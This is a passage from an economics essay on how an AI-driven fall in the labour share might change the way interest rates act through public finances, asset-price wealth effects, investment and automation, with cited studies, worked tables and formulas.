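If output is unchanged, the extra interest from a rise in rates takes up a share of government revenue about 12 per cent larger than before. If output is 50 per cent higher, that share is about a quarter smaller than before, even though revenue has fallen relative to national income. A smaller labour-tax base therefore makes the budget more sensitive to interest rates if growth is weak or the government borrows much more.

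Governments could well borrow more even if growth is good. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model what happens in the 27 countries of the European Union if capital takes over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output rises by 12 per cent. If public services grow as much as households want them to, the deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of output, mostly because more income goes to lightly taxed capital. If the government keeps the quantity of services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.5 per cent of output. In this model, the deficit therefore depends more on what governments decide to spend than on the loss of labour taxes. The model leaves out interest on public debt, which would make any increase in the deficit larger.

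The US government already has a large debt to service. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 99 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 120 per cent in 2036, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Net interest is projected to rise from 3.2 to 4.6 per cent of GDP over the same period, according to CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). The 2036 figure would be about a quarter of federal revenue. Faster growth has raised interest rates in the past, according to a Yale Budget Lab report described by Fortune (2026). If it did so again, it would help less than the table implies.

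Changes in the policy rate take years to reach most public debt. British government bonds had an average maturity of 13 years between 1993 and 2021, and the government keeps paying the old rate until a bond matures. But a rate change affects the public finances almost at once for the part of the debt that the central bank has bought, because it paid for those bonds by creating reserves, on which it pays the policy rate.

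As in the HANK models, the effect on demand depends on what the government does with the interest it saves. Suppose a one-point rate cut has fed through to the whole debt of 100, so that the government saves 1 a year and bondholders lose 1. If the government pays this to workers who spend 60 per cent of it, and bondholders reduce their spending by 5 per cent of their loss, total spending rises by 0.55. If the government uses the saving to reduce its debt instead, total spending falls by 0.05. With a low labour share and a large public debt, rate cuts could reach workers partly through benefits or lower taxes instead of jobs, but only if the government passed the savings on.

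After a rate rise, the government has to pay more interest on its debt. If it had lost much of its tax base and could not easily borrow more, it might cut spending or raise taxes straight away. This would deepen the fall in GDP, as in the UK-HANK simulations. Interest rates could therefore affect the economy more overall, even while they affected jobs and wages in private firms less.

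## Would asset prices take over as the main channel?

Asset prices would probably matter more after a large fall in the labour share, but they are unlikely to become the main channel. If capital's share of income rises from 40 to 60 per cent, interest rates would affect 50 per cent more wealth. But most of that wealth would belong to rich people, who seem to spend only about 1 to 3 cents a year of each extra dollar. Share prices could have a larger effect through investment, especially if optimism about AI is keeping them high.

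### Why a rate change moves asset prices

Investors pay less today for a share in future profits when they could earn more on bonds. At an interest rate of 5.5 per cent, a payment of 100 due in a year is worth 94.8 now, because 94.8 would grow to 100 by then. The loss from a higher rate builds up with every year of waiting:

| When 100 is due | Value today at 5.5% | Value today at 6.5% | Change |
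|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 94.8 | 93.9 | −0.9% |
| In 10 years | 58.5 | 53.3 | −9% |
| In 30 years | 20.1 | 15.1 | −25% |

A company that investors expect to earn most of its profits in the 2040s is therefore more exposed to interest rates than one with steady profits now. But the table's figures apply only if the rate stays a point higher for the whole period. If it goes back to 5.5 per cent after a year, each of the three payments loses only about 0.9 per cent of its value.

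Higher share prices can raise spending even if nobody sells a share. Bigot and Espic explain in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (2026) that owners expect to have more to live on in the long run, can borrow more easily and need to save less as a precaution. For example, someone whose pension pot has grown may decide to pay less into it.

A rate cut raises the price of a share without raising the dividends it will pay. An owner who keeps the share and lives on the dividends has the same income as before, while a young person saving for retirement has to pay more for the same future income. People might therefore spend less of a gain that comes from lower interest rates than of one that comes from higher expected profits. Most estimates of spending out of wealth do not separate the two kinds of gain.

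### Wealth in the reference case

A simple formula gives the value of all the capital in the economy relative to a year's output:

wealth / output = capital share / (r + δ).

Here r is the annual return owners require, and δ is the depreciation rate. Depreciation shrinks the income from today's capital, so a buyer pays less for the capital.

If r is 5.5 per cent and δ is 15 per cent, wealth is 0.40 / 0.205, or 1.95 times output, before the labour share falls, and 0.60 / 0.205, or 2.93 times output, afterwards. A permanent one-point rise in r lowers these figures to 1.86 and 2.79. Owners lose just under 5 per cent of their wealth in both cases, but the loss equals 0.09 of a year's output before the fall and 0.14 after it. If owners cut spending by 1 cent for each dollar they lose, spending falls by 0.09 or 0.14 per cent of output. At 3 cents, it falls by 0.27 or 0.41 per cent. These results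 are the same whether or not AI makes the economy 50 per cent larger, because they are measured relative to output.

Central banks rarely change rates permanently, and not all capital wears out at 15 per cent a year, which is closer to the rate for computers than for buildings. The next table shows how much these two assumptions matter.

| One-point rise in r | Fall in spending at 1 cent per dollar, before and after (% of output) | Fall in spending at 3 cents per dollar, before and after (% of output) |
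|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.09 → 0.14 | 0.27 → 0.41 |
| Lasts three years | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| Lasts one year | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| Permanent, with depreciation of 5% | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.99 → 1.49 |

Shares may last longer than any of these assets, because companies replace their machines and often grow. If investors expect a company's payouts to grow by 2 per cent a year, its value is next year's payout divided by (r − 2 per cent). A permanent rise in r from 5.5 to 6.5 per cent lowers that value by 22 per cent. The same rise lasting one year still lowers it by only about 1 per cent. In practice, share prices can react more, since a rate rise may also make investors less willing to take risks.

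The British studies in the first section found that a one-point rise in the policy rate lowers output by 0.5 to 1.4 per cent. Those rises were temporary, so the fairest comparison is with the rows for one and three years, which show a fall of at most 0.2 per cent once the labour share is lower. Asset prices also have little effect in the models before the labour share falls. In Kaplan and colleagues' main HANK model, share prices and returns on illiquid assets together slightly reduced the rise in consumption after a rate cut.

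### How much of their wealth do owners spend?

The effect of share prices on spending is hard to measure because share prices also rise when people expect the economy to do well. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, deal with this by comparing American counties. When the whole stock market rises, residents of counties with more shares gain more. If they spend some of the gain, local restaurants and shops should hire more people, while local factories that sell to the whole country should not. The researchers find this pattern, and they find no sign of a difference between the counties before the market rose.

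Chodorow-Reich and colleagues use a model to convert the effect on jobs into an effect on spending, and estimate that shareholders spend about 3.2 cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth. If monetary policy did not respond, a 20 per cent rise in share prices, about a normal year's movement, would raise total US pay by at least 1.7 per cent and hours worked by at least 0.7 per cent after two years.

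Using national data, Federal Reserve economists Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025) get a lower figure in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*. They estimate that Americans spend just over 1 cent of each extra dollar of stock wealth, compared with 5 cents for housing. For wealth of all kinds, the highest-income fifth of households spend 0.8 cents per dollar, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. As wealth became more concentrated, the average fell from 3.3 cents before 2012 to 2.7 cents afterwards, and Beach and colleagues conclude that this weakens monetary policy.

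The lower figure for shares may be an underestimate. If the Federal Reserve cuts rates whenever share prices fall, and this keeps spending steady, national data will show little connection between share prices and spending even if shareholders respond strongly. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues make this point about national data in general. Their own estimate avoids the problem but relies on a model in which share prices change because people revise their beliefs about how productive capital will be, not because interest rates change. A range of 1 to 3 cents seems reasonable when a rate change moves share prices, though the upper end is more doubtful.

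Some estimates fall well outside this range. Ma (2025), writing in Fortune, reports an estimate of 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010, whereas Beach and colleagues find the opposite trend. Estimates in the older studies that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues review range from almost zero to 15 cents.

There is more agreement that richer people spend a smaller share of what they gain. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, by Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, uses data on the shares that individual Swedish households own. It finds that the less wealthy half of households spend 23 per cent of a rise in the value of their shares, while the wealthiest 30 per cent spend about 3 per cent. All groups spend dividends more readily than paper gains. An AI company that reinvests its profits may therefore raise its owners' spending less than one that pays them out, even if both make their owners equally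 rich.

Owners' spending also has to become someone's pay before it can create further rounds of demand, so the labour share matters here too. For each extra dollar of stock wealth, pay in a county's shops, restaurants and other local services rises in Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' model by

spending per dollar of wealth × local multiplier × labour share.

In the reference case, owners' spending response grows by half and labour's share of each dollar falls by a third. These changes cancel exactly (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), so a permanent rate rise takes the same amount out of wages in the first round as before, 0.16 per cent of output at 3 cents. Because the multiplier from the employment section falls from 1.61 to 1.37, the total fall in spending grows by only 27 per cent, from 0.44 to 0.56 per cent of output, although wealth has grown by 50 per cent.

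### Who owns the shares?

More than half of American households own shares, mostly through funds and retirement accounts, but most of them own little. The richest tenth hold 88 per cent of the shares that households own outside retirement accounts (Liverance, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*, 2026). The richest 1 per cent hold more than half of household stock wealth (International Business Times, *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs*, 2026). They own 88 times as much stock as the poorer half of the population (Duprey, *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*, 2026). Together, these figures imply that the poorer half own roughly 0.6 per cent of household stock wealth.

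The Federal Reserve's latest wealth survey found that only 19.0 per cent of families owned shares directly in 2025, down from the previous survey. The typical holding among those families had risen by 83 per cent to $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). If families cut their annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a 5 per cent fall in share prices would lead a family with $30,000 in shares to spend $45 less a year.

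### Has the stock market been driving consumption?

American consumption grew by 2.1 per cent in 2025, despite new tariffs, high inflation and high uncertainty. Bigot and Espic attribute about half of this growth to rising household wealth. They estimate how consumption moved with income, benefits, credit, unemployment, share prices and wealth between 1990 and 2019, and apply those estimates to 2025. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose by around 80 per cent from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025.

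Bigot and Espic also find that wealth has explained a growing share of the changes in consumption since the early 1990s, whereas Beach and colleagues find that people spend less of each dollar of wealth than they used to. Both can be true because households now hold more of their wealth in financial assets, whose prices move a lot, so the total effect can grow even as the effect per dollar shrinks. The same would happen on a larger scale in the reference case.

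Spending by income group fits this account but does not prove it. Between January 2023 and March 2026, real retail spending grew by about 7.6 per cent among households earning over $125,000, about 3 per cent among middle-income households and just over 1 per cent among those earning less than $40,000, according to New York Fed figures in Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026). Low-income households also faced higher inflation than average, which would have held back their spending whatever share prices did.

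Writing in the newsletter The Overshoot in October, Klein (2025) disagreed that the consumption boom depended on shares, arguing that the recovery in spending was fairly broad and that the rich had not contributed unusually much by past standards. Central bank economists mostly see at least some effect. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) lists wealth-driven consumption among the forces heating the US economy. *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), makes the same point about the United States and, to a lesser extent, the euro area.

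This evidence suggests that a rate change which moved US share prices substantially would affect consumption. The evidence is indirect, because the market rose mainly on expectations about AI while interest rates were fairly high. The effect on consumption would be weaker in a country like France, where shares make up 15 per cent of households' gross wealth, compared with nearly 40 per cent in the United States. Many of the shares French households own are also in unlisted family businesses. Bigot and Espic expect rate changes to affect the French economy mainly through credit and income.

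### House prices and the people who react to them

For many households in Britain, the most important asset is their home. Housing is the only illiquid asset in the UK-HANK model, so the model can show how house prices affect different people, but not how share prices do. Albuquerque and colleagues simulate the path of house prices after a one-percentage-point rate rise, while holding wages, interest rates and everything else fixed. House prices fall by about 0.9 per cent, and consumption falls by about 0.3 per cent at its lowest point.

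When house prices fall, people with mortgages cut their spending most. Those near their borrowing limit can now borrow less against their homes, so they save more in case they need money. Others save because they can afford a larger home. Renters also spend less, even though they benefit from cheaper housing, because some start saving for a deposit. Outright owners barely change their spending, since almost all of them stay in their homes and a temporary fall in price doesn't affect them.

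Housing wealth in UK-HANK is 6.3 times annual income, so a 0.9 per cent fall in prices reduces owners' wealth by about 5.7 per cent of a year's income. If consumption is roughly equal to income, households cut their spending by about 5 pence for each pound of housing wealth they lose, close to the 5 cents per dollar that Beach and colleagues estimate for American housing.

A fall in the labour share could therefore weaken the response to asset prices per pound of wealth, even as it increased total wealth. If AI mainly makes companies more valuable, a larger share of wealth would belong to people who, like the outright owners, have no need to change their plans when prices move. Workers with mortgages would still react strongly to house prices, but their homes would make up a smaller share of total wealth.

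### When optimism pays for the investment

Share prices also influence how much firms invest, and during an AI boom this might matter more than their effect on shareholders' spending. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) models an economy in which workers live on their wages, capitalists own all the capital, and AI capital takes over some of the workers' tasks. Firms invest more when the market value of existing capital exceeds the cost of building it. The ratio of that value to that cost is called Tobin's q.

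Capitalists save more as they get richer, which makes them willing to hold capital for a lower return. An economy that has already built a lot of AI capital can therefore sustain it, while an otherwise identical economy with little AI capital continues to have little. Investors who judge returns correctly never pay enough to move the economy past the threshold between these two states, but overoptimistic investors might.

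In Caballero's model, investors believe at first that capital earns x₀ percentage points a year more than it really does. As returns disappoint them, the belief fades according to

x = x₀ / (1 + ht),

where t is time in years and h is how quickly they learn at the start. With h at 0.5, for instance, an initial belief of 4 points falls to 2 after two years and to 1 after six. Meanwhile, each additional unit of AI capital reduces the optimism that the boom needs to continue, until it needs none at the threshold. If the economy gets there in time, share prices fall back but the capital remains. If optimism runs out first, prices crash and the capital stock gradually shrinks to its old level.

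The model has no central bank, so its implications for interest rates have to be inferred. If investors believe they will earn an extra percentage point of return, share prices respond much as they would if the return investors require fell by one point. A policy that raised the required return by one point would then cancel roughly one point of optimism. Early in the boom, this could be enough to stop it, in which case a temporary rate rise would permanently leave the economy with less capital and lower wages. Once the economy has crossed the threshold, the same rise would lower share prices and delay some investment without changing where the economy ends up. The effect of a rate rise would depend heavily on its timing, and estimates from ordinary years would be a poor guide.

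In the model, the real interest rate rises during a boom anyway because so many firms want to invest. A central bank that only matched this rise would not add to the pressure. The danger comes from raising rates by more than that, which is difficult to judge at the time.

Caballero's account of consumption during the boom almost reverses the usual wealth effect. Capitalists are richer on paper but consume less, because the extra investment uses up output they would otherwise have consumed. This follows from assuming that the economy is always fully employed. When some workers are idle, investment and consumption can rise together, as they did in the United States in 2025.

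The same assumption understates the harm a crash would do to workers. Wages in the model never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails. But if falls in share prices work like rises, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' estimate implies that a 25 per cent drop would lower total pay by about 2 per cent unless policymakers responded. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, an Atlanta Fed study (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), also projects substantial declines in US consumption if the S&P 500 falls by 25, 35 or 50 per cent.

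The theory is still changing. In Caballero's February 2026 version, the boom required investors to keep sharing the same beliefs, but those beliefs did not have to be wrong. Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, drew on that version in *AI and monetary policy* (2026) and warned that a loss of confidence could set off a self-fulfilling crash. Caballero's numerical examples are illustrations rather than estimates for any real economy, so they cannot show whether a threshold exists or how close the United States might be to one.

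### Foreign owners and AI news

Some of the people who gain or lose from a country's share prices live abroad. Lane notes that investors in the euro area hold a lot of US technology shares. When the Federal Reserve raises rates and these shares fall, part of the cut in spending happens in Europe. In the reference case, if owners spend 3 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, a permanent one-point rise in rates lowers domestic owners' spending by 0.41 per cent of output. If foreigners owned a quarter of the wealth, the fall would be 0.31 per cent.

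If AI moved income from European workers to the shareholders of American companies, the employment channel in Europe would weaken, and the asset prices that gained importance would depend more on the Federal Reserve than on the European Central Bank.

Share prices also move for reasons that have little to do with central banks. AI firms' share of the US stock market's value rose from 24 to 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. They also report that software companies' shares fell in February 2026, when AI threatened to disrupt their business. The market normally moves by about 20 per cent in a year, while a one-percentage-point rate rise lasting a year lowers the value of shares by about 1 per cent through discounting.

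These swings give central banks more demand shocks to offset, though they do not make a rate change less effective. With 60 per cent of income going to capital, a 20 per cent fall in asset prices would remove wealth worth 59 per cent of a year's output. If households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, spending would fall by 1.8 per cent of output, compared with 1.2 per cent when capital received 40 per cent of income. Consumption could then follow the stock market more closely while the central bank's influence on it hardly grew.

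### If more people owned shares

Wider ownership could make asset prices a much stronger channel, because people outside the richest fifth seem to spend far more of each dollar of wealth. Beach and colleagues estimate that they spend 7.5 cents, compared with 0.8 cents for the richest fifth. The next table applies these estimates to a permanent one-point rate rise when the capital share is 60 per cent.

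| Top fifth's share of all wealth | Average spending per dollar of wealth | Fall in spending (% of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 cents | 0.20 |
| 70% | 2.8 cents | 0.38 |
| 50% | 4.2 cents | 0.56 |
| 20% (equal average wealth in each fifth) | 6.2 cents | 0.84 |

If the top fifth holds 70 per cent of wealth, the average is close to the 2.7 cents that Beach and colleagues find for recent years. With a capital share of 40 per cent, spending would then fall by 0.26 per cent. If AI raised the capital share to 60 per cent and the top fifth's share of wealth to 90 per cent, spending would fall by only 0.20 per cent. Greater concentration could therefore make the asset-price channel weaker than it is today, despite the extra wealth.

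The figures in the lower rows are probably too high. People outside the top fifth have much of their wealth in houses, which they can borrow against, and they might spend less of a gain in a pension fund they cannot touch for decades. They might also spend a smaller part of each dollar of wealth once they owned more. *Wealth Heterogeneity and the Marginal Propensity to Consume out of Wealth* (Garbinti, Lamarche and Savignac, 2025) links differences in spending out of wealth across Europe to home ownership, mortgage markets and age as well as to wealth inequality, so spreading wealth more evenly would not have the same effect everywhere.

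New York Fed economist Juan Morelli reaches the opposite conclusion in Liberty Street Economics' *Has Broader Stock Market Participation Changed How Interest Rates Affect the Economy?* (2026). In his model, shareholders borrow to buy their shares. A rate rise lowers share prices and raises their borrowing costs, so they cut their spending more than people who own no shares. When more households own shares, each shareholder holds fewer and owes less. Share prices and investment then react less to the rate rise. In the model, output responds 20 per cent less when 55 per cent of households own shares than when 25 per cent do.

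US data offer some support. Between 1990 and 2007, shareholders cut their consumption more than others after unexpected rate rises, but the gap narrowed as more people bought shares. Industrial production also became less responsive. Consumption reacts more in states where fewer people own shares. Morelli cautions that much else changed in the same period. Bloesch and Weber, for example, attribute a weaker response to imports and the shift towards software.

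The main difference between the two approaches is that in the table, a rate rise is assumed to lower asset prices by the same amount whoever owns the assets, whereas in Morelli's model prices fall less as ownership spreads. His result depends on shareholders who borrow, which describes some wealthy investors much better than people with a workplace pension. If workers acquired AI shares mainly through pension funds, without borrowing, their consumption would probably become more sensitive to share prices, while share prices and investment could become less sensitive to interest rates.

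Wider ownership would also replace some of the income that workers lose. If the extra 20 per cent of national income that goes to capital reached workers as dividends, and they spent 60 per cent of it, as they do with wages, the multiplier would return to 1.61. Some of the effect that monetary policy now has through pay would then come through dividends, though more slowly, because companies can wait years before paying out higher profits.

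## Does cheaper credit create jobs or speed up automation?

Cheaper credit would probably create jobs first and speed up automation later. In the first year or so after a rate cut, firms have more orders but few new machines, so they need more people. If rates stay low for several years, some firms will use the cheap credit to automate jobs, though nobody seems to have measured how many jobs would be lost to AI this way. After a large fall in the labour share, monetary policy would probably work more through investment, but less of the income from that investment would go to workers.

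### What a rate cut does to investment

A firm that buys a machine gives up the interest it could have earned on the money, and the machine loses value every year. These add up to the user cost of capital, r + δ, where r is the real interest rate and δ is the depreciation rate. A rate cut lowers the user cost even if the firm pays in cash. The table shows the effect of a cut from 6 to 5 per cent, using invented depreciation rates.

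| Asset | Value lost per year | Annual cost per 100 invested, at 6% | At 5% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 3% | 9 | 8 | −11% |
| Factory machine | 10% | 16 | 15 | −6% |
| AI server | 25% | 31 | 30 | −3% |

Interest is a small part of the cost of equipment that becomes obsolete within a few years, so a rate cut encourages investment in servers less than in buildings.

On the other hand, an economy that relies more on capital has to invest more just to replace what wears out. If all capital income is a return on equipment and buildings, replacement investment equals δ × capital share / (r + δ) as a share of output. With r at 6 per cent and δ at 10 per cent, replacement investment rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent of output in the reference case. A rate cut that raises investment by 4 per cent then adds 1.5 per cent of output in the first round instead of 1 per cent. With the multipliers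 from the employment section, the total rise in output grows from 1.61 to 2.05 per cent, but the part that workers receive falls from 0.97 to 0.82 per cent. If capital's extra income came from market power, firms would have no extra equipment to replace, and the larger rise in output would disappear.

Investment already matters more to monetary transmission than its size suggests. *Micro Jumps, Macro Humps* (Auclert, Rognlie and Straub, 2020) estimates a HANK model that matches both the spending of Norwegian lottery winners and the slow response of the US economy to rate changes. Holding investment fixed in the model, with the same path for the real interest rate, makes the peak effect on output 69 per cent smaller and the total effect over five years 84 per cent smaller. In a model with a single household, the loss is only 38 per cent, which is investment's own contribution to output. The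 loss is larger in HANK because investment creates pay that households with high MPCs spend.

Kaplan and colleagues traced half of the consumption response to wages, but their method does not explain why wages rose. Auclert and colleagues look for the cause by changing the interest rate in one kind of decision at a time and calculating the effect on the whole economy. If only firms' investment decisions reflect the lower rate, output rises by about 65 per cent as much as it does when all decisions reflect it. Much of the employment channel may therefore start with the cost of capital.

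This result depends partly on households being slow to notice rate changes. In the estimated model they take about 15 quarters on average to update their view of the economy, so they hardly respond to the interest rate itself. Auclert and colleagues cite survey estimates that imply about 5 quarters for consumers, although people may learn of a change without acting on it. In UK-HANK, where households update about twice as often, intertemporal substitution matters more than the cost of capital.

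Some of the pay also goes to workers abroad. Countries that build a lot of digital infrastructure often import the equipment, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, and exporters such as Korea and Malaysia have gained from higher equipment prices. If a third of the investment in the example above went on imports, rather than none, the total rise in output would be 1.37 per cent instead of 1.61.

### Investment and inequality together

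Bilbiie, Känzig and Surico (2021), in *Capital and Income Inequality*, add investment to the two-agent model. As before, λ is the share of households that live hand to mouth, and χ is the sensitivity of their income to total income. Investment makes up a fraction I of income and rises by η per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. A 1 per cent rise in consumption then goes together with a rise in income of m per cent, where

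m = (1 − I) / (1 − ηI).

The effect of a rate cut on consumption, relative to RANK, becomes (1 − λ) / (1 − λχm). If λ is 0.3 and η is 2, the results are:

| Sensitivity of hand-to-mouth income (χ) | No investment | Investment is 20% of income | Investment is 30% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.47 |
| 1.5 | 1.27 | 1.75 | 3.29 |

When investment is 20 per cent of income, unequal income and investment strengthen each other's effect. Unequal income alone raises the effect to 1.27 and investment alone raises it to 1.17. Multiplying the two gives 1.49, but together they raise it to 1.75. Investment raises total income, hand-to-mouth households receive more than their usual share of the increase and spend it, and savers respond by investing more. The value of 3.29 is again too close to the formula's limit to take literally.

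AI could either strengthen or weaken the response of consumption to a rate cut in this table. A larger capital share means more investment, which strengthens the response. But if firms expand with AI instead of staff, wages make up a smaller share of extra income than of existing income, which lowers χ and weakens the response. If χ fell from 1 to 0.5 while investment rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the response would fall from 1.17 to 0.95.

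Taxes could reverse this by redistributing income from capital. In Bilbiie and colleagues' fuller model, giving hand-to-mouth households part of that income makes monetary policy much stronger, because capital income rises a lot in booms.

The simple model assumes that investment follows income and does not distinguish between kinds of investment. A warehouse can invest by buying more shelves or by buying robots to replace its packers, and these have very different effects on employment.

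### More orders or fewer workers?

A machine that costs 200,000 and loses 10 per cent of its value each year has an annual cost of 32,000 at an interest rate of 6 per cent and 30,000 at 5 per cent. Cutting the rate from 6 to 5 per cent therefore makes the machine cheaper than a person for jobs that cost the employer between 30,000 and 32,000 a year. The cut makes no difference to a job that costs 20,000, where a person is still cheaper, or to one that costs 50,000, which the employer would already have automated if the machine could do the work. For an AI system that costs 100,000 and loses 25 per cent of its value each year, the annual cost falls only from 31,000 to 30,000, so the cut puts fewer jobs at risk.

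Employment depends on how much firms produce and how many workers they need per unit. A rate cut raises production (the demand effect) and can reduce the number of workers needed per unit (the automation effect). Suppose people do 60 of every 100 tasks and a cut raises output by 1 per cent. If people keep all 60 tasks, employment also rises by 1 per cent. If machines take over one of the 60, at about the same cost as the workers they replace, firms need 1.7 per cent fewer workers for a given output, and employment falls by 0.7 per cent. The two effects cancel when machines take over about 0.6 of a task in every 100.

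In the reference case, people do only 40 of every 100 tasks. Automating another 0.4 of a task would then cancel out the jobs created by extra demand, and automating one whole task would lower employment by 1.5 per cent. The fewer tasks people still do, the less automation it takes to outweigh the extra demand.

Fornaro and Wolf study these two effects in a model they first published in 2021. Firms can use either machines or people for a range of tasks, and at a certain interest rate the two cost the same. Cuts that stay above or below this rate raise employment in the usual way. A cut that crosses it can lower employment, because firms switch many tasks to machines at once. In a more realistic version, where people are better at some tasks than others, the switch is gradual, but a lower rate can still reduce employment over some range.

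The demand effect dominates at first because it takes time to build machines and change how a business works. A short-lived rate cut may never produce much automation, since firms base such decisions on interest rates over several years. Small cuts are also less likely to change which tasks machines do. A lower rate can increase automation only if people still do some tasks that existing technology could automate.

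AI could create a backlog of tasks that firms could automate but have not yet. A long period of low rates could then lead to much more automation than it would have twenty years ago. Once firms had caught up, low rates would create jobs in the usual way until the technology improved again.

Fornaro and Wolf also simulate a rate rise of one percentage point, half of which remains after a year. Employment falls at first. Firms then let some machines wear out and give tasks back to people, so employment recovers much faster than output and rises above its original level. They describe the model's parameters as purely illustrative, and in the simulation firms can move only about 0.5% of tasks between people and machines.

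Low rates can benefit workers who keep their jobs. The model can have two stable situations with full employment, one with high interest rates, little automation and low wages, and the other with low rates, more automation and higher wages. Wages are higher in the second because cheap finance lets firms build many more machines, which makes each worker more productive. A long enough period of high rates can push the economy from the second into the first, where it stays even after employment has recovered.

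Britain after 2008 looks a little like an economy where expensive credit leads firms to hire people instead of investing. Employment recovered fairly quickly, but investment, productivity and real wages stayed weak. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that weak demand may have led firms to use people instead of capital. But the Bank of England's policy rate was very low in those years, so expensive credit would have had to come from lenders' caution, not from the central bank.

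Other evidence is mixed. Fornaro and Wolf cite research by Jordà and colleagues which finds that monetary expansions raise productivity. This fits their model, but ordinary investment could also explain it. The US finding in the employment section, that unexpected tightening reduces routine employment, is evidence against the model, because routine workers should eventually benefit if expensive credit makes firms return tasks to people. However, that benefit might come after the period the data cover.

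### Cheaper machines or more expensive workers?

Firms may also automate after a rate cut because labour becomes more expensive. *Automation and Nominal Rigidities* (Fueki, Katsuki and colleagues, 2023) presents a Bank of Japan model in which monetary easing raises wages and firms respond by replacing workers with machines. Output rises by more than it would without automation, and the lower costs hold back inflation. The effect is largest when wages can rise freely but prices are slow to change. As in Fornaro and Wolf's model, it also depends on how many tasks firms could still automate.

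A rate cut could encourage firms to adopt AI more by raising wages than by making finance cheaper. A one-point cut lowers the annual cost of the AI server in the first table by about 3 per cent, so a 3 per cent pay rise would make the server about as much more attractive relative to workers. But if firms can easily expand with AI instead of hiring, a rate cut may not raise wages much, which would leave them less reason to automate further.

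Ferlaino's model combines both causes. The number of tasks that machines do depends on wages relative to the cost of renting machines, and a 1 per cent rise in that ratio moves about one task in every hundred to machines. When interest rates rise, the rental cost falls because firms want fewer machines, but wages fall by more, so firms give tasks back to people.

After a rate rise, workers who own no shares accept a smaller fall in wages than workers who do, so firms return fewer tasks to them. In the version of Ferlaino's model where capitalists are a separate fifth of the population, employment initially falls less than in the single-household version but stays below its original level throughout the recovery.

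It is unclear why employment should fall less at first when firms return fewer tasks to people. Ferlaino himself says that returning tasks softens the initial fall, which would suggest the opposite. The sizes of the effects are also doubtful, since output falls by more than 3 per cent, over twice the highest British estimate for a one-point rise in interest rates.

If a rate cut has the opposite effects, it would lead to less additional automation in an economy divided into workers and owners. Employment would rise less at first than Fornaro and Wolf's model implies, but the increase would last longer.

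These models all let firms add machines over time. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, assume instead that the amount of capital is fixed in the short run. In their model, AI reaches only one of two sectors, and wages cannot fall. A rate cut of 1.48 percentage points restores full employment if AI makes workers in that sector more productive in the tasks they keep, but the cut has to be 3.34 points if AI takes over their tasks and has the same effect on output. In their later work on AI, Fornaro and Wolf consider whether central banks could cut rates that far.

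When the amount of capital is fixed, cheap credit cannot speed up automation, because firms competing for the same machines only push up the cost of using them. Brault and colleagues worry that low rates could instead delay an inevitable change by keeping people in jobs that AI would otherwise take over. Fornaro and Wolf expect low rates to bring that change forward. Both could be right at different times, since building many data centres takes a few years rather than a few months.

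### How sensitive is AI investment to interest rates?

AI investment is still too small in most countries to make much difference to the overall effect of a rate change. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that spending on data centres, the equipment inside them and factories for IT hardware has reached 0.8 per cent of GDP in the United States and just over 1 per cent in Australia. They do not estimate how this spending responds to interest rates, but the table at the start of this section allows a rough calculation.

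The equal-weights model implies that firms would want about 3 per cent more servers if the interest rate fell permanently from 6 to 5 per cent. They replace a quarter of their servers each year, so adding the extra ones within a year would raise that year's purchases by about 13 per cent. The same percentage increase in all US data-centre spending would equal 0.1 per cent of GDP. In later years, purchases would be only 3 per cent higher than before the cut. A temporary cut would presumably have a smaller effect.

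This could change quickly. Companies in the industry expect global AI investment to grow from $500 billion to $3–4 trillion by 2030. If AI investment reached 5 per cent of a country's GDP, the same calculation would give a first-year increase of about 0.7 per cent of GDP, although much of the equipment might be imported.

AI firms used to pay for most of this investment from their own cash, but spending has grown so fast that they increasingly borrow. They issued $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, and their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from about 4 to 8 per cent. Loans from private credit funds, a type of non-bank lender, grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025.

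If interest rates were one percentage point higher on all the bonds from 2025 and all the private credit loans, AI firms would pay about $4.4 billion more a year, less than 1 per cent of global AI investment. The larger risk is that lenders stop lending. If bond investors get nervous, a company that depends on new loans may have to stop building, while one that invests its own profits can carry on.

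A firm with plenty of cash can still respond to interest rates. In the simplest model in Winberry, Auclert and colleagues' (2025) *New Keynesian Economics with Household and Firm Heterogeneity*, firms have all the finance they need, and an extra dollar of cash does not change their investment. They still invest more when the interest rate falls, because future profits are then worth more today.

A rate cut gives firms that cannot borrow as much as they want a second reason to invest, because it raises their sales and leaves them with more cash. In the version of the model with such firms, the average firm invests about 50 cents of an extra dollar. The average weighted by firm size is only 5 cents, because the firms short of finance are mostly small. Changes in cash flow therefore account for only about 15 per cent of the investment response to monetary policy.

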